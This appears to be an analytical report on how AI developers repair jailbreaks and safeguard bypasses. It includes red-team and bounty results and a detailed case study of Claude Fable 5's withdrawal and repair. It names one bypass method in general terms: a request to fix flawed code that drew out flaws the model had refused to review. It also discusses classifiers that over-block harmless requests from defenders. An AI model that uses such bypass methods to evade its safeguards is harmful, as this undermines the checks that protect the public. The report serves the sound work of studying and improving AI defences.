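Small increases in a classifier's false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it blocks, add up over many updates. Sangfor updated its classifier for 15 new threats in three months. If each update raised the false positive rate by 0.02 percentage points, 15 updates would raise it by 0.3 points. On a service with 10 million harmless conversations, a classifier that started with a rate of 0.05% would go from blocking 5,000 of them to blocking 35,000. Developers therefore need to review old fixes as well as add new ones.

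A fix is especially likely to block legitimate users in cybersecurity because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from helping with penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, until it has better ways to limit such help to people it knows to be legitimate. Verified access could reduce the number of defenders each fix affects, but the developer would have to check their identities.

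A fix can also be too narrow. In June 2026, after a report about Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that it targets the reported prompt and leaves the model's abilities unchanged. This is true of any classifier's effect on a model's abilities, so the model can still answer if an attacker finds a different way to make the request.

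Blocking an attack on one company's models also does not protect other companies' models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the leaderboard tests described earlier found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI notes that a person refused by one model can take the same request to another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about such weaknesses, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the agreement.

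### Models that the developer can't recall

These repairs don't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can release a corrected version or a separate classifier, but people who want to misuse the model can keep using the old copy without the classifier, so those copies remain exposed indefinitely.

A fix for an open-weight model helps only if whoever runs a copy installs it. In a jailbreak, that person may be the attacker, who has no reason to do so. In an indirect prompt injection, the operator is usually a victim, such as a company that uses the model to process its email. The company will want the corrected version, but its staff have to learn about the fix and install it.

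Organisations that host open-weight models themselves may have a lot to fix. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests published by Gray Swan in December 2026. Within 15 attempts, prompt injections compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said that these organisations need to know that the model behaves reasonably by default.

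Developers can still improve the next open-weight model. One researcher wrote a universal jailbreak in September 2025, later tried it on 23 models, and found that the newest open-weight ones resisted it better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave harmful answers 99.4% of the time with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, while its successor, Kimi K3, did so about 20% of the time. But anyone who prefers Kimi K2.5 can keep using it.

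### How long repairs have taken

Few public reports include both the date a developer learned of an attack and the date a fix took effect. The table gives the time between the two dates, or the closest available limit, for four reports.

| Case | Developer learned of it | Fix in place | Repair lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, from CAISI | 2025 | Within one business day | One business day or less |
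| Private testers' findings on GPT-5.6 | From 3 June 2026 | Before launch in July | At most about five weeks |
| Technique that Amazon researchers used on Claude Fable 5 | Between 9 and 12 June 2026 | By 1 July | About 19 to 22 days, with the model offline from 12 June |
| Universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI | October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |

These cases don't provide a reliable average fix time. The ChatGPT Agent flaws were security faults, which developers may be able to fix in ordinary software without retraining a classifier. The GPT-5.6 findings came from tests before launch, so the time taken to fix them did not add to the time the released model was vulnerable. Developers are also more likely to publicise fast fixes than slow ones.

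Newer Grok models were much more resistant to the jailbreak from September 2025, but SpaceXAI has not confirmed a deliberate fix. The improvement could equally have come from general safety work.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports, rate them, notify every affected company and publish how long each developer took to fix them. Software security has had a similar body since 1988, the US CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates repairs between companies and publishes advisories once fixes are available. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. Developers don't have to take part, and published fix times would be informative only if the organisation also stated whether each fix covered the attack method or just the reported prompt.

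## Claude Fable 5: one model from testing to repair

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July. In those three weeks, researchers at Amazon got past one of its safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and Anthropic trained a new classifier. Many groups tested the model, and most of the important dates are public, so readers can compare several defences on one system.

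Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. The underlying model is very good at hacking. In one of Anthropic's tests, based on flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, until then the company's most capable public model, did so in 8.8% of trials. Fable 5's safeguards are meant to prevent attackers from using this greater hacking ability.

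### Testing before release

Fable 5 screens cyber requests with a probe of the model's internal activity, followed by a separate classifier. This two-stage design is modelled on the constitutional classifiers described earlier. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the requests that this system blocks. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges and on attacks from its automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long tasks. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the model could do some of the work before a block.

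Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it planned to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak. Most of the red-teaming used offensive tasks that Anthropic wrote, such as developing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that if the new model failed, the cause would be the safeguards and not a lack of ability. The table shows the results Anthropic published with the model.

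| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours by 5 June | No universal jailbreak, two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
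| AISI | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single offensive questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak, about five on another technique | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Probably Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No success |
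| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Completed none of the tasks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

The public bounty has the largest numbers but is weaker evidence than those numbers suggest. Participants attacked a stand-in with the same classifier but a different probe. They had no direct programming access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. They averaged about one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts were probably quick variations. By the rule of three, the rate of universal jailbreaks was below about one in 33,000 attempts, but this estimate applies only to people working under these restrictions.

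Anthropic's automated attacker could go back after being blocked and split a task into smaller pieces, as a real attacker might. It completed 73% of the short tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, compared with 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic considers the remaining successes minor because some of the tasks were simple and also useful to defenders.

AISI made the most progress against Fable 5's own safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer offensive security questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI cautioned that these interim results came from a short test and do not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models. AISI was still testing when Anthropic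 released the model.

The safeguards did well on long tasks and badly on single questions, measured against Anthropic's expectation of several days. Anthropic could still say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by its definition, though a tester who counted only answers to single questions might have disagreed.

In scans for known attacks, all 30 of the unnamed partner's public jailbreaks failed on Fable 5, but 11 from 0DIN's catalogue worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The two scans may have covered different subjects. The partner tested only cyber requests, for which Fable 5 has special classifiers, and 0DIN doesn't name the subjects of its 11 successes.

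Franco's results fit this explanation. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 6.1% of all harmful requests to Fable 5 but on only 0.4% of the cyber ones, compared with 11.4% of the cyber requests to Opus 4.8. On Fable 5, the same attack succeeded 13.7% of the time on requests related to child safety. Attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way succeeded in 21 of 46,956 attempts on Fable 5, or 0.04%.

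Most testers tried to complete plainly offensive tasks. ALICE came closest to finding the problem that later took the model offline, because it noticed that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently.

### From release to withdrawal

Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have removed Fable 5's restrictions and posted screenshots of outputs on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It argued that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers. Anthropic also reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the classifiers. SecurityWeek reported no independent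 check of either account.

0DIN attributes the government's action to this viral post, but Anthropic and reporters who spoke to officials trace it to Amazon. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Amazon's researchers gave the models open-source code with published flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but repaired it when they asked for a fix. The model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could also learn about the flaw from the answer.

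Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

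The order was an export control, a rule that restricts the supply of technology to foreigners. It covered people abroad and non-citizens in the US, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### The dispute over severity

The government gave several reasons. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Even a modest jailbreak would add to that worry. David Sacks, a White House adviser, focused on the jailbreak. He said it had breached the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's cyber capabilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive,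 Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports that unauthorised people gained access to an earlier restricted Mythos model in April, which gives some support to the fear of diversion. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group of using Amazon's technique. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that the evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the suspicion in their talks.

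In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the bypass as narrow and said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor, already known and discoverable with other public models. It also argued that every developer's safeguards have weaknesses of this kind, so recalling every model that has one would halt nearly all releases. According to Axios, a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that officials had not objected.

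Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on the jailbreak's severity. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and called the behaviour ordinary defensive work. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws but not uniquely so. Most of them had not seen Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of how useful the model was to defenders than of how serious the bypass was. In late June, CNAS treated the severity as unresolved and blamed the lack of a standing government process for assessing such reports.

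Anthropic later published its own comparison, in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on what Amazon obtained, but it is weaker on what someone else could have obtained with the same request. Finding flaws that were already published, or that researchers had planted, doesn't show whether Fable 5 would reveal flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic's account doesn't include a test of this, and the government has not published its technical evidence. Running the same requests on code whose flaws weaker models miss would come much closer to settling the question.

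The exploit code also makes the case less clear-cut than Anthropic suggests. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should allow and block. On that list, finding flaws that other tools can find is low-risk, but exploit development is in a higher-risk group that the classifiers should block. Amazon's single exploit demonstration seems to belong in the higher-risk group, although it would rate very low on the draft severity scale because weaker models could match it.

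The directive may also affect how future reports reach developers. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A company that expects a report to lead to a shutdown within hours has less reason to invite testing by anyone who might pass the results on. Kahn could not establish when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

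### The repair and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for about two weeks to review the evidence, and trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. Fortune (2026) reported that the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, before the public regained access to Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and its main protection is control over who may use it.

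Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give information too general to help an attacker. The 99% figure does not cover other techniques. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

Blocking this technique had little practical benefit. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. The block can prevent harm only when Fable 5 would have found a flaw that Opus 4.8 can't.

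The new classifier flags more harmless requests from ordinary programmers, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Its July list includes debugging and the repair of simple flaws among the benign uses that the classifiers should allow. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. After the model returned, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the fix had weakened it, because defenders whose requests trip the classifier now get a weaker model while attackers can use other models. Her judgement is more credible because she criticised the fix after advising Anthropic, but she gives no measurements either.

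### The exposure windows

Withdrawing the model ended the exposure 19 days before the repair took effect. The table uses whole days and counts a window as closed once access ended on 12 June. Amazon's technique was first used between the model's release and Amazon's call on 11 June.

| Attack | Window opened | Window closed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's technique, as it happened | 9 to 11 June | 12 June | 1 to 3 days |
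| Amazon's technique, if Fable 5 had stayed online until the new classifier | 9 to 11 June | 1 July | 20 to 22 days |
| 0DIN's 11 jailbreaks, before the withdrawal | 9 June | 12 June | 3 days |
| 0DIN's 11 jailbreaks, after the return | 1 July, if they still worked | Unknown | Unknown |
| AISI's jailbreak for single questions | No known outside use | Unknown | Unknown |

The window for Amazon's technique was most likely three days, because asking a model to fix code is so common that somebody probably did it on the first day. Past misuse is also almost impossible to find, because an attacker's request to fix code would look like thousands of others in the logs. If Moussouris is right that the request was legitimate, there was no window.

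Unlike a fix, withdrawing Fable 5 stopped every jailbreak of the model, including those nobody had reported, but it also cut off legitimate users. 0DIN's jailbreaks may have started working again on 1 July, because Anthropic designed the new classifier for a different behaviour.

The 19 days between the model's withdrawal and return include negotiations with the government, and Anthropic hasn't said when the classifier was ready, so the period doesn't show how quickly Anthropic can repair a safeguard. Because the model was offline, staff also had no need to limit exposure by deploying a rough filter first. Most reported jailbreaks get far less attention from management, so an ordinary repair could take longer, or it could take less time without the negotiations.

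A single release is also too little evidence to judge the tests that preceded it. The tests found no universal jailbreak, and none was public by 30 June, but the model had been available for only three days. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online. The withdrawal may have been worthwhile if the technique could have revealed flaws that other models miss. If the technique gave attackers nothing new, the withdrawal prevented little harm and users lost nearly three weeks of access. Judging a testing programme would take many releases, with the same tests before each and a consistent record of the jailbreaks that followed.

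### Fable 5.1

The repaired Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's leaderboard tests in July, and Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. In that model's *System Card* (2026), the company reports stronger cyber capabilities than Mythos 5 had and a correspondingly wider safety margin. Even so, it says Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.

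Fable 5.1 also lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 does. Less than three months earlier, the government had shut down Fable 5 over a request that obtained a version of this help. A technique that was treated as a jailbreak is now close to a permitted use, though Anthropic still intends to block riskier later steps, such as developing exploits. A library that stored Amazon's prompts as a regression test would now need a different scorer, because it should no longer count finding the flaws as a failure.

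Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that doesn't rule out jailbreaks that rank lower on its draft severity scale.
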